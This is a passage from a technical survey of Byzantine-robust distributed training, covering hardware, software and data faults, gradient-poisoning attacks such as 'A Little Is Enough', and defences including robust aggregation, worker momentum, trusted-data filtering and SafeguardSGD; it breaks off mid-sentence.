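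The errors also came and went. On two machines the error rate peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts a heavy load on the system. One machine showed no error until step 450. On another, frequent measurement partly suppressed the fault. That machine rarely failed when the researchers stopped to compare results after each part of the model, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared less often and the chips were busier.

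When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate, the parameters drifted away from those of the healthy machine, but the loss in pretraining (the long first phase of training) stayed practically the same. Fine-tuning, a shorter phase that adapts a trained model to a task, was riskier. On a reading-comprehension task, the loss jumped on some machines and mostly recovered. On one machine it jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got 0% of the test questions right, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine.

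Meta is more cautious, and argues that training absorbs only a limited subset of silent errors. Ma and colleagues concede that their pretraining runs may have been too short, or their model too small, to show loss spikes. Faulty machines are hard to find, so other researchers inject errors into healthy ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped a single exponent bit during the gradient computation of a small language model and varied how often they did so over 1,000 steps.

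| Steps with a fault | Loss at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

These rates are far higher than any seen in practice, and the model ran on one GPU, so there were no gradients from loyal workers to offset the bad ones. The experiment still shows that training recovers if there are enough clean steps between faults.

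Some brief faults do lasting damage, though. Common training methods divide each step by a running average of past squared gradients. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, a single corrupted gradient drove that average to infinity, so every later step was zero and training stopped. The usual safeguard is clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length. Clipping prevented this failure, but it shrinks a gradient of infinite length to zero. In ordinary distributed training, where the server takes the mean of the workers' gradients, one infinite message would make the mean infinite, and clipping would then remove every worker's contribution to that round.

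The immediate jump in the loss does not reliably show how much harm an error will do. Xia and colleagues injected errors into different parts of two small language models. The worst lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the vectors a model uses to compute how much each word should influence the others. Those errors barely changed the loss when they occurred. Errors in most other parts caused bigger jumps that faded.

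### Networks, software and data

Messages get lost when a connection fails. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. The fast network between the machines accounted for 1,599 incidents, or 2.9%. The software reported these errors. Undetected changes to messages should be much rarer inside a data centre, since networks check their traffic with parity bits or error-correcting codes. Phones on a weak wireless signal drop out far more often, and Dorfman and colleagues also list routine maintenance as a reason machines come and go.

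Software changes often during training. In the same three months, ByteDance's engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data, and each change can introduce a bug or remove one. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in the largest jobs in one month, Wan and colleagues traced 41 to the engineers' own code and 21 to the hardware or other infrastructure. Some bugs are intermittent even when the code doesn't change. In a data race, for example, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The *Laguna* developers found bugs of this kind with checks they had built to catch defective chips.

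Unlike a bad chip, a bug in a software update can make every worker Byzantine in the same round, because all workers usually run the same code. Median-based aggregation does not help in that case.

Bad records spoil only the batches that contain them. Wan and colleagues mention that engineers sometimes skip such batches to remove a jump in the loss.

The data may also be good but wrong for the purpose. *Robust Distributed Optimization With Randomly Corrupted Gradients* (Turan, Uribe and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to complete English text from what its users type. A multilingual user types in English during working hours and in another language afterwards. For an English model, this user is loyal during the day and Byzantine in the evening, without any fault or ill will. (If the model were meant for both languages, the user would be loyal all day.)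 Many users in the same time zone finish work at about the same time, so Byzantine users could easily be in the majority in some rounds.

### Attackers who behave correctly part of the time

An attacker may not control when a worker is Byzantine. Turan and colleagues note that a firewall may block some attempts to take over a machine, and that defenders may detect a successful attempt after an unpredictable delay and repair the machine. To the server, the worker turns Byzantine and later becomes loyal again. They describe this switching with a Markov chain, a simple model of random changes between states.

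Dorfman and colleagues suggest that an attacker may also switch between good and bad behavior to avoid detection. If the server judges each worker by its average error over the last 100 rounds, a worker that is off by 10 in one round and exact in the other 99 has an average error of only 0.1. If the server gives more weight to workers with a good record, an attacker can behave well until it gains that weight and use it later. A lazy worker who is paid to contribute computing time could save money by skipping the calculation in some rounds and resending an old gradient, as long as audits are rare.

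Byzantine workers may also wait because an attack can do more damage in some rounds than in others. A few of them can form a majority when few workers take part in a round. An attack in the last rounds leaves no time for the model to recover. The fine-tuned model that ended with 0% accuracy failed by accident, but an attacker with only one chance would benefit from attacking at the same point in training.

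Dorfman et al. and Turan et al. describe these attacks to motivate their fault models, not to report incidents. Nobody has estimated how often the attacks happen in a way that can be compared with the hardware figures.

### Together or alone, brief or long, large or hidden

A proof depends less on why a vector is wrong than on which workers fail at the same time, for how long, and by how much.

| Cause | Who fails together | How long | Size of the error | Evidence |
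|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective chip | Usually one worker | One calculation or many, recurring for months | From negligible to infinite | Counted in production |
| Network failure | One worker, or all on the same link | Until the link recovers | Message missing, rarely altered | Reported failures counted |
| Software bug | Possibly every worker | Until the next fix | Anything | Partly counted |
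| Bad record | One worker | Rounds that draw the record | Diluted by the rest of the batch | Known from practice |
| User's habits | Users with the same routine | Hours | Moderate | Invented example |
| Attacker | All machines it controls | Its own choice, unless discovered | Its own choice | Assumed |

Suppose each of 100 workers is faulty in 1% of rounds. If they fail independently, the chance that half or more fail in the same round is about 1 in $10^{71}$. If a shared cause makes them fail together, all 100 fail in one round out of 100. Each worker's record looks the same in both cases, so a server that examines workers one at a time cannot tell the two cases apart.

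How long a fault lasts matters mostly for methods that use a worker's past messages. A worker that fails in 100 scattered rounds out of 10,000 has mostly good messages in its recent history, and the server can use those to offset the bad one. If the 100 rounds are consecutive, the recent history soon contains only bad messages. Without such a defence, it may make little difference whether the faults are scattered or consecutive. Altenbernd and colleagues got a final loss of 4.33 with about ten faulty steps scattered over the run, and 4.35 with nine in a row.

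Infinite values and NaNs are easy to spot, but an error of 5% of the gradient is hidden by the gradient noise $\sigma$ once $\sigma$ is larger than the error. The accidental errors on Ma and colleagues' machines shrank along with the gradient as training went on. An attacker, however, can keep its error at the size of the noise and point it in the same direction every round, which causes the error floor.

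## What can be proved if different workers may fail in every round

Training can reach a good model even if a different set of workers fails in every round, but some error remains. Chen and colleagues proved in 2017 that this error is small when each worker computes its gradient on a large sample. Karimireddy and colleagues later proved that no method can remove this error when gradients are noisy, regardless of how much information the server keeps from earlier rounds.

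### Averaging in groups before taking a median

Chen and colleagues spread $N$ training examples, drawn from the same distribution, evenly over the $n$ workers. Each worker keeps its $N/n$ examples throughout and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. An attacker controls up to $q$ workers in each round, so $\delta=q/n$, and may pick different ones in the next round. The loss is strongly convex, and the server knows $q$.

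Before training starts, the server divides the workers into $k$ groups. In each round it averages the gradients within each group and takes the geometric median of the $k$ averages. With $k=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and with $k=n$ it is the geometric median of all the messages. One Byzantine worker can ruin the average of its group, so $q$ of them can ruin up to $q$ groups. The good groups have to be in the majority, with a little to spare:

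$$2(1+\epsilon)\,q\le k\le n,$$

where $\epsilon$ is any fixed positive number. If 5 of 100 workers may fail in any round, 20 groups of five are enough, because at most 5 of the 20 averages are bad. Ten groups of ten are too few, since the attacker could ruin half of them.

The spare groups are there for bad luck. Even without a Byzantine worker, a group may hold unrepresentative examples. If at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the averages lie within a distance $r$ of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within

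$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

of it. With 20 groups, 5 of them ruined by faults and one by bad luck, $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the median is off by at most $3.5r$.

Larger groups have less noisy averages, and in Chen and colleagues' analysis the final error grows with $\sqrt k$, though they suspect that this is a weakness of the proof rather than of the method. However, Yin and colleagues point out that the method fails if every group contains a Byzantine worker. With 100 workers in 20 groups, an attacker needs only ten well-placed workers to corrupt half the averages. If the geometric median is taken over all 100 messages instead, most of the messages still come from loyal workers when 49 workers are Byzantine.

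### Gradients that are accurate everywhere at once

The hard part of the proof is that the rounds depend on each other. After the first round, the model depends on all the workers' data and on whatever the Byzantine workers sent, and the workers then reuse the same examples.

At some values of $x$, the average gradient over a group of examples will by chance be far from the true one. An attacker that knows all the data can look for such a value and steer the model towards it. The standard statistical guarantee that an average over many examples is probably accurate doesn't cover this case, because it assumes $x$ was chosen before anyone looked at the data, and the attacker influences $x$ after looking.

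Chen and colleagues solved this by proving accuracy for all $x$ together, a property called uniform convergence. Let $\bar g_j(x)$ be the average gradient over the examples of group $j$, and $x^*$ the minimum of the loss. With high probability, most groups satisfy

$$\|\bar g_j(x)-\nabla f(x)\|\le \xi_1+\xi_2\,\|x-x^*\|\quad\text{for every } x,$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ shrink as the groups get more data.

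The proof uses a fine grid over the parameter space. At each grid point, the group's gradient has only a tiny probability of being inaccurate, and these probabilities add up to a small number over the whole grid. The gradient cannot change much between neighbouring grid points, so it is also accurate at all other values of $x$. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters $d$, so each group needs at least of the order of $d\log(N/k)$ examples. That is a lot for a large neural network, whose loss isn't strongly convex anyway.

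Once the bound holds for every $x$, it applies however the model reached its current value. It also applies whichever workers are faulty, because it concerns the data stored on the workers, and a Byzantine worker's data are intact even while it sends false messages. In any round at most $q$ groups contain a Byzantine worker, and all other groups send exactly the averages that the bound covers. The attacker therefore gains nothing by changing which workers are faulty from round to round. Altered data would corrupt a group's average in every later round as well, so Chen and colleagues count machines with altered data over the whole run.

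### The error that remains

Each update is now a step of exact gradient descent plus a limited error. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Then, with high probability and for some constant $c$,

$$\|x_t-x^*\|\le\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}\right)^{t}\|x_0-x^*\|+c\sqrt{\frac{dk}{N}} .$$

In Chen and colleagues' example of linear regression, $\mu=L=1$ and the factor in brackets is 0.933, so 100 rounds reduce the first term to about a thousandth of its initial value. The second term does not depend on the number of rounds. Making the first term much smaller than the second gains little, so on the order of $\log N$ rounds are enough.

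If the server uses only slightly more than $2q$ groups, the final error is of order $\sqrt{dq/N}$. Without faults, the best possible method has an error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. For a million examples ($N$), 100 parameters ($d$) and five faulty workers ($q$), these errors are about 0.022 and 0.010, ignoring constants, and only more data would reduce them.

Chen and colleagues thought the factor $\sqrt q$ might be avoidable, and Yin and colleagues soon improved on it. Below, $s=N/n$ is the number of examples per worker, and we omit $d$ and logarithms.

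| | Error from faults | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median of group averages | $\sqrt{\delta}/\sqrt{s}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta/\sqrt{s}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |
| Lower limit for any method | $\delta/\sqrt{s}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ |

If one worker in a hundred is faulty, the trimmed mean reduces the error due to faults to a tenth. Yin and colleagues state their theorem for a fixed set of faulty workers, although they also rely on bounds that hold for all $x$ at once.

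### A server that does not wait

These methods need all the messages of a round at once. In asynchronous training the server handles each gradient as it arrives, so it has nothing to compare the gradient with. Yang and Li solve this in BASGD by giving the server $k$ buffers, each shared by several workers. With 15 workers and 5 buffers, for example, each buffer serves three.

When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends back the latest parameters, so the worker can continue working. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule to the $k$ averages, updates the model and empties the buffers. When that rule is the median, Yang and Li suggest using $2r+1$ buffers if up to $r$ workers may be bad.

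The buffers also stop Byzantine workers from gaining influence by sending more messages. A worker that sends a thousand gradients while the others send one each still spoils only one buffer. But each update has to wait for the slowest buffer, and if none of the workers assigned to a buffer responds, training stalls. So after a set time without an update, the server empties all buffers and redistributes the workers that are still responding.

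Very late workers are still loyal by Yang and Li's definition, but they also count towards $r$ because the robust rule has to tolerate them. Suppose the server updates the model 50 times while a worker is computing. The worker's gradient is correct for the old parameters, and it differs from the gradient at the new ones by at most $L$ times the distance the model has moved. Yang and Li can bound that distance if the delay is at most $\tau$ rounds. Beyond $\tau$ they have no bound, so they must allow for any vector, as they do for a Byzantine worker.

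Their main result for BASGD has the form

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)+A_1 .$$

Delays of up to $\tau$ rounds increase only the first term, so they slow training down without raising the error floor. The constant $A_1$ is a property of the robust rule. If $G$ is the rule's output when no gradient is late, then for all $x$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\cdot G\big]\ge\|\nabla f(x)\|^2-A_1 .$$

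The left-hand side measures how far downhill a step goes on average. An exact gradient would give $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and the rule can fall short of that by at most $A_1$. Once the squared gradient norm is smaller than $A_1$, the next step may lead uphill.

The theorem is useful only if $A_1$ is small, and Yang and Li don't show that it is. They assume that the gradient's length is at most some $D$, and prove that $A_1\le D^2$ if the rule's average error is at most $D$. This adds no information about the squared gradient, which the assumption already limits to $D^2$. If the rule's error is at most a tenth of $D$, the same reasoning gives $A_1\le D^2/10$, which is more informative. They also prove a more general bound, but its floor grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, and faster if gradients arrive late, so it is of little use for neural networks.

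The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and Li trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with 30 workers, three of which multiplied their gradients by −10 before sending them. BASGD still performed fairly well, while Kardam, an earlier asynchronous method that filters gradients as they come in, did not converge. They also counted how many gradients Kardam's filters had dropped.

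| Byzantine workers Kardam was set to expect | Loyal gradients dropped | Byzantine gradients dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.12% | 51.08% |
| 8 | 56.53% | 56.44% |
| 14 | 89.07% | 89.08% |

Kardam's filters did no better than chance. BASGD also added little running time. The version with a trimmed mean and worker momentum took 1,191 seconds, compared with 1,172 for ordinary asynchronous SGD and at least 1,522 for Kardam.

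### What a changing set costs a memoryless method

A memoryless method treats each round separately, so it makes little difference whether the same workers fail each time. The definition of a $(\delta,\kappa)$-robust rule covers every possible loyal set, so it still applies when that set changes from round to round.

Recent theory often still assumes a fixed set of honest workers. Ruan and colleagues, for instance, minimise the average loss of a single unknown set of honest workers. If all workers draw from the same data source, however, the floor remains of order $\kappa\sigma^2$ when the set changes. The attacker may even see the gradients before choosing which workers to take over. This can bias the remaining loyal gradients, but it adds only a term of order $\delta\sigma^2$, which is no larger in order than the existing floor.

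### Two problems with the same messages

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the floor is unavoidable by constructing two one-parameter training problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions. In both problems, most workers send $\mu x$ and a small fraction $p$ send $\mu x-\sigma/\sqrt p$. The unusual messages move the mean by $p\cdot\sigma/\sqrt p=\sigma\sqrt p$.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
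|---|---|---|
| Loss | $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2-\sigma\sqrt p\,x$ | $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2$ |
| Best $x$ | $\sigma\sqrt p/\mu$ | 0 |
| Source of the unusual messages | Loyal workers whose noise is rarely large | Byzantine workers |
| What the server should do with them | Include them in the mean | Ignore them |

The noise in Problem A is legitimate. It is zero on average, and its variance is $\sigma^2(1-p)$, just within the limit of $\sigma^2$.

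With $\sigma=\mu=1$, $p=0.04$, 100 workers and the model at $x=0$, the server receives on average 96 zeros and four messages of −5. In Problem A the mean of these messages, −0.2, is the correct gradient, and the best $x$ is 0.2. In Problem B the correct gradient is 0, so the model is already at the best $x$. A server that takes the median will stay at 0, which is wrong in Problem A, while one that takes the mean will move toward 0.2, which is wrong in Problem B. The safest target is 0.1, which is off by 0.1 in both problems.

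The argument is complicated because the number of unusual messages varies at random in Problem A but can never exceed $\delta n$ in Problem B. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set $p=\delta/6$, which makes the average number a sixth of the limit. If $\delta n\ge 4(1+\ln T)$, the number then stays within the limit in all $T$ rounds with probability at least one half. For $\delta=0.1$ and a million rounds, this condition requires about 600 workers.

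The appendix of their paper takes the squared distance between the two solutions and multiplies it by $\mu$:

$$\mu\left(\frac{\sigma\sqrt p}{\mu}\right)^2=\frac{\sigma^2p}{\mu}=\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{6\mu}.$$

This gives the right order, $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, but not the exact loss. The point halfway between the two solutions has an excess loss of $\delta\sigma^2/(8\mu)$ in each problem. Once we account for the messages matching only with probability one half, the argument guarantees an expected excess loss of $\delta\sigma^2/(96\mu)$ in at least one of the two problems.

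The construction depends on rare, large noise. If the server knew that the noise followed a bell curve, four messages of −5 among 96 zeros would be suspicious. Yin and colleagues' lower limit, which has $\delta$ in place of $\sqrt\delta$, suggests that such knowledge could reduce the squared error from order $\delta\sigma^2$ to order $\delta^2\sigma^2$. That is much smaller when few workers are Byzantine, but still not zero.

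### Small errors that add up

An error too small to notice in one round can do damage over many, because random noise partly cancels and a constant error does not. Suppose the server's combined gradient has random noise of 0.1 and a constant error of 0.02 in each round. After 25 rounds, the accumulated noise is typically 0.5, and so is the accumulated error. After 10,000 rounds, the noise is typically 10 and the error is 200.

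A constant error in the gradient would keep the model drifting on a flat loss. On a strongly convex loss, the true gradient grows with the distance from the minimum, and the drift stops where this gradient cancels the error. An error of 0.02 moves the model by 0.02 if $\mu=1$, but by 2 if $\mu=0.01$. This is why $\mu$ appears in the denominator of the floor.

"A Little Is Enough" (Baruch et al., 2019) describes an attack of this kind. For each parameter, the Byzantine workers send the mean of the loyal gradients minus $z$ standard deviations. They choose $z$ so that they and the loyal workers even further out in the same direction together form a majority. With 30 workers, 6 of them Byzantine, they need ten such loyal workers, which makes $z$ about 0.21. If the noise follows a bell curve, roughly five-sixths of the loyal values are further from the mean than the Byzantine values, so a filter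 for outliers would remove loyal workers first.

When Karimireddy and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of every robust rule they tested dropped significantly unless the workers used momentum. In Yang and Li's tests of the attack, all methods did about equally well with 3 Byzantine workers out of 30, where $z$ is only about 0.05. With 6 Byzantine workers, BASGD did considerably worse than its variant with worker momentum.

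### Why memory stops helping

The lower bound also covers methods in which the server remembers every message it has received but ignores who sent it. It applies to any method that would give the same result if the workers' names were shuffled separately in each round. The server therefore cannot avoid the bound by keeping a running average of its own past updates.

Knowing which worker sent each message helps if the set of Byzantine workers is fixed. In the example with $p=0.04$, each worker in Problem A sends −5 in about four of every 100 rounds, so after 100 rounds about 98 of the 100 workers have done so at least once. In Problem B with a fixed set, at most 24 workers ever send −5 (since $\delta=6p=0.24$). Worker momentum and SafeguardSGD both use this difference. SafeguardSGD keeps a record of each worker and excludes those that look suspicious.

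An attacker that can change the set of Byzantine workers in every round can remove the difference by taking over a random 4% of the workers, having them send −5, and picking new ones in the next round. The complete record of Problem B, including the workers' names, then looks just like that of Problem A. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if the set may change in every round, the lower bound applies to all methods and convergence to the exact minimum is impossible. The model may still be good enough if $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ is small.

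The attacker picks its workers at random, and each worker fails in about 4% of rounds, independently of the others, as one would expect of an ordinary intermittent fault. The harm comes from the faulty messages all being wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Unrelated accidents on different machines would not be expected to match in this way, so the floor describes a worst case that accidental faults will rarely reach.

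### More data per gradient, less room for error

Chen and colleagues allow the set of Byzantine workers to change in every round and still prove convergence. This is consistent with the lower bound because they prove convergence only to within a statistical error, which is the same error floor that the lower bound establishes.

Their workers average over $s=N/n$ examples. If the gradient of a single example has noise of 1 in each of the $d$ parameters, the noise of a worker's message is $\sigma=\sqrt{d/s}$. Expressed as a distance from the minimum, the floor is then of order

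$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt\delta}{\mu}=\frac1\mu\sqrt{\frac{d\,\delta}{s}}=\frac1\mu\sqrt{\frac{dq}{N}},$$

which, apart from the factor $1/\mu$ that Chen and colleagues treat as a constant, is their final error. They accept it because $N$ examples determine the best model only to within $\sqrt{d/N}$ even if nothing goes wrong. Karimireddy and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples, so an ordinary method without faults could get as close to the minimum as one likes. Against that standard, any floor is a failure.

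Workers can therefore lower the floor by averaging each gradient over more examples. In the example with $p=0.04$, averaging over 10,000 examples instead of one reduces $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.01 and the distance between the two solutions from 0.2 to 0.002. But every round then requires 10,000 times as much computation. This may be practical for a method that needs only about $\log N$ rounds, but nobody would go through the whole dataset for each update of a large neural network.

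Variance reduction lowers the noise in gradients with less computation. A worker occasionally computes the exact gradient on all its data at a reference point, then uses it to correct the gradients it estimates from small samples. The correction improves as the model converges. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) combines such a method with a robust aggregation rule and proves convergence for strongly convex losses. Reducing the noise makes it harder for Byzantine workers to disguise harmful gradients as random variation.

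### A trusted dataset on the server

A server with its own trusted examples could soon tell Problem A from Problem B. In Problem A, 4% of examples produce the unusual gradient, while in Problem B none do. If the problem were A, the probability that 100 trusted examples included no unusual gradient would be only 1.7%.

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), each worker trains the model for a few steps on its own data and sends the resulting parameters to the server. The server calculates the loss $f_S$ of each worker's model on trusted examples, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The server does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine. Any worker may be Byzantine in any round, as long as at least one is loyal.

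One loyal worker is enough because the comparison is with the trusted data and not with the other workers. Suppose the server simply keeps the model with the lowest $f_S$. That loss is no higher than the loss of any loyal worker's model, and so no higher than their average. If $f_S$ differs from the true loss $f$ by at most $e$ everywhere, then

$$f(x_{t+1})\le\frac{1}{|G_t|}\sum_{i\in G_t}f(x_{t+1,i})+2e,$$

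where $G_t$ is the set of loyal workers in round $t$ and $x_{t+1,i}$ is the model that worker $i$ sends. The Byzantine models have dropped out. A Byzantine worker can still get its model chosen, but only if that model is about as good as a loyal one. Nothing in the inequality refers to earlier rounds, so the set can change freely.

The error floor now depends on the server's data. If loyal training closes 10% of the gap to the lowest loss in each round, an extra $2e$ per round leaves a gap of up to $20e$. Kritharakis and colleagues put $e$ at the order of $1/M$ for $M$ trusted examples, under suitable assumptions. That seems optimistic, since an average over $M$ independent examples normally has an error of order $1/\sqrt M$. They omit the full proof, and the inequality applies only when the server keeps a single model, whereas their method averages a group.

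They tested the method with ten workers, five of which attacked from round 15 of 50 onwards. In a sign-flipping attack, the workers reverse the direction of their updates. In a label-flipping attack, they train on wrong labels. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent after the attack starts. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, signs flipped | CIFAR-10, labels flipped | MNIST, labels flipped |
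|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | 67.0 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 98.4 |
| MultiKrum | 66.6 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 49.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 66.4 | 2.3 | 33.2 | 41.3 |
| Mean | 67.3 | 1.9 | 31.8 | 36.7 |

With half the workers Byzantine, no rule that relies on a majority has any guarantee, so the median's failure is expected. MultiKrum did well on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST with flipped labels. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that MultiKrum selects models that resemble each other, and the models of five workers trained on the same wrong labels can resemble each other more than the loyal workers' models do. The same five workers attacked throughout, so the experiment does not test a changing set of Byzantine workers.

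The trusted dataset was also large. It came from CIFAR-10's 10,000 official test images, about half of which were set aside for evaluation. The server kept the other 5,000 or so, which was as many as each worker had for training, so it could have trained on them itself.

In many applications the server has no such data. Yang and Li avoid storing examples on the server because doing so in federated learning raises the risk of privacy leaks and may create legal problems. The trusted examples also have to resemble the workers' data. Kritharakis and colleagues used data from a single source in their experiments and leave other cases to future work. If a hospital treats unusual patients, its model may do badly on the server's examples, and the server would discard an honest contribution in every round.

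## Methods that remember each worker and assume the culprits stay the same

A server without trusted data can still get below the error floor by taking into account what each worker sent in earlier rounds. Averaging over many rounds reduces a loyal worker's noise but not a steady bias. In worker momentum, the workers do the averaging. In SafeguardSGD, the server keeps a record of each worker and expels those whose record looks wrong. Both methods have convergence proofs that assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers.

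### Worker momentum

Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average instead of its latest gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues define it as

$$m_{t,i}=(1-\beta)\,g_{t,i}+\beta\,m_{t-1,i},$$

where $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the length of the memory. The gradient from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. These weights add up to 1, so a worker that adds the same error to every gradient ends up with that same error in its momentum. Noise that is independent from round to round partly cancels, and once the average has settled its variance is

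$$\sigma^2(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

The noise in a loyal worker's message therefore falls from $\sigma$ to about $0.23\sigma$ at $\beta=0.9$ and $0.07\sigma$ at $\beta=0.99$.

This greatly weakens "A Little Is Enough". At $\beta=0.99$, the shift of $0.21\sigma$ that 6 attackers among 30 workers could previously hide puts their messages three standard deviations from the loyal mean, where there are hardly any loyal messages. The attackers can hide again by reducing the shift to about $0.015\sigma$, but that does only a fourteenth of the damage.

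The drawback is that the average is out of date. Its gradients are on average $\beta/(1-\beta)$ rounds old, which is 9 rounds at $\beta=0.9$ and 99 at $\beta=0.99$, and the model has moved in the meantime. The steps must be small enough for old gradients to remain roughly right. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof uses a step size of $(1-\beta)/(8L)$, where $L$ is again the fastest rate at which the gradient can change.

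### Convergence without a floor

The theorem combines momentum with any rule whose expected squared error is at most $c\,\delta$ times the expected squared distance between two loyal messages, for some constant $c$. The trimmed mean qualifies, with $c$ about 4.2 at $\delta=0.1$. The two medians and Krum qualify if the server first averages each message with its nearest neighbours. Leaving out constants and terms that vanish faster, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that

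$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)} .$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows, so there is no floor. The lower bound for memoryless methods doesn't apply, because shuffling the workers' names between rounds would mix up their averages. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, $1/n+\delta$ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds as it would without faults. Adding workers hardly helps, since $\delta$ makes up most of the sum.

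For the error to reach zero, $\beta$ must depend on the length of the run. In the theorem, $1-\beta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so a run a hundred times as long needs a memory ten times as long. If $\beta$ stays fixed, the proof guarantees only that the error falls to order $\delta\sigma^2(1-\beta)$.

Karimireddy and colleagues also introduced their own rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$, caps the length of each message's difference from $v$ at $\tau$, and adds the average of these differences to $v$. In the ten-worker example with the message of −1000, $v=1$ and $\tau=0.5$ give 0.95. No message can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. The proven constant for this rule is $c=4000$, and only for $\delta\le0.1$, which makes the bound useless for runs of ordinary length. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constant.

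Their main experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five aggregation rules and $\beta$ set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. The Byzantine workers used one of four attacks. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate with every rule, especially against "A Little Is Enough" and against an attack that sends a small multiple of the gradient with its sign reversed. Centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers. The number of attackers is unclear, because the main text gives 5 for most attacks and 11 for the reversed gradients, while the appendix gives 11 throughout. The appendix also gives a shift of 1.06 standard deviations for "A Little Is Enough", which fits 11 attackers, since 5 would have allowed only about 0.25. If there were 11, the result is stronger than it appears from the main text.

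### Bringing the average up to date

Variance-reduced methods correct the old average for the model's movement. When the model moves from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$, the worker computes the gradient of the same training example $z_t$ at both points and uses the difference:

$$v_{t,i}=\nabla f(x_t;z_t)+\beta\,\big(v_{t-1,i}-\nabla f(x_{t-1};z_t)\big).$$

The two gradients come from the same example, so most of their noise cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with this correction the squared gradient falls as $T^{-2/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for ordinary momentum. Cutting it to a hundredth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000 times. Each round requires two gradient computations, and the proof applies only if the gradients of single examples change smoothly, as well as the gradient of the overall loss.

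*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) presents a method of this kind, Byz-VR-DM21, and a simpler version, Byz-DM21. In both, each worker keeps a running average of its running average, which halves the variance again when $\beta$ is close to 1. To save bandwidth, a worker sends only the largest entries of the change since its last message (the top 10% in one experiment), and the server adds them to a copy it keeps for that worker.

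The rates are the same as before, $T^{-1/2}$ for Byz-DM21 and $T^{-2/3}$ for Byz-VR-DM21, but they now hold for compressed messages and for workers with different data. When the data differ, a floor of order $\kappa\zeta^2$ returns, where $\zeta^2$ bounds how far the loyal workers' true gradients differ from their average. More memory cannot remove this floor, because the disagreement between workers is the same in every round.

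Li and colleagues divide the workers into an honest set and a Byzantine set, both of which stay fixed over time. They minimise the average loss over the honest set, so their objective also depends on that set staying the same. They tested the methods on a small classification task with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine. Both versions converged quickly under all four attacks. Byz-VR-MARINA, an earlier variance-reduced method that occasionally computes full gradients, was also fast but fluctuated considerably.

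### SafeguardSGD

The server in SafeguardSGD looks for bias in each worker's record. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start with a list of trusted workers that includes everyone. In each round the server then does the following:

1. It divides each trusted worker's gradient by the number of trusted workers and adds the result to that worker's running sum.
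2. It looks for a median worker, meaning one whose sum lies within a distance $\theta$ of the sums of more than half of all $n$ workers.
3. It strikes off any worker whose sum is more than $2\theta$ from the median worker's. That worker's gradients no longer count from the next round on.
4. It moves the model using the plain average of the gradients from the workers that were on the list at the start of the round.

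Over $t$ rounds, a loyal worker's noise adds up like $\sqrt t$, while a steady bias adds up like $t$. A small bias harms the model by building up slowly, and the same build-up makes it visible in the worker's sum.

With $\theta$ proportional to the square root of the window length, apart from a logarithm, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability the server never removes a loyal worker. A Byzantine worker may stay on the list forever, but only if its sum remains close to the others. Over a window of $W$ rounds the Byzantine workers can then push the model by at most the order of $\delta\sqrt W$. The loyal workers' noise contributes about $\sqrt{W/n}$. The squares of these two amounts add up to $W(\delta^2+1/n)$, and the number of rounds needed to bring the squared gradient below $\varepsilon$ is, apart from logarithms, of order

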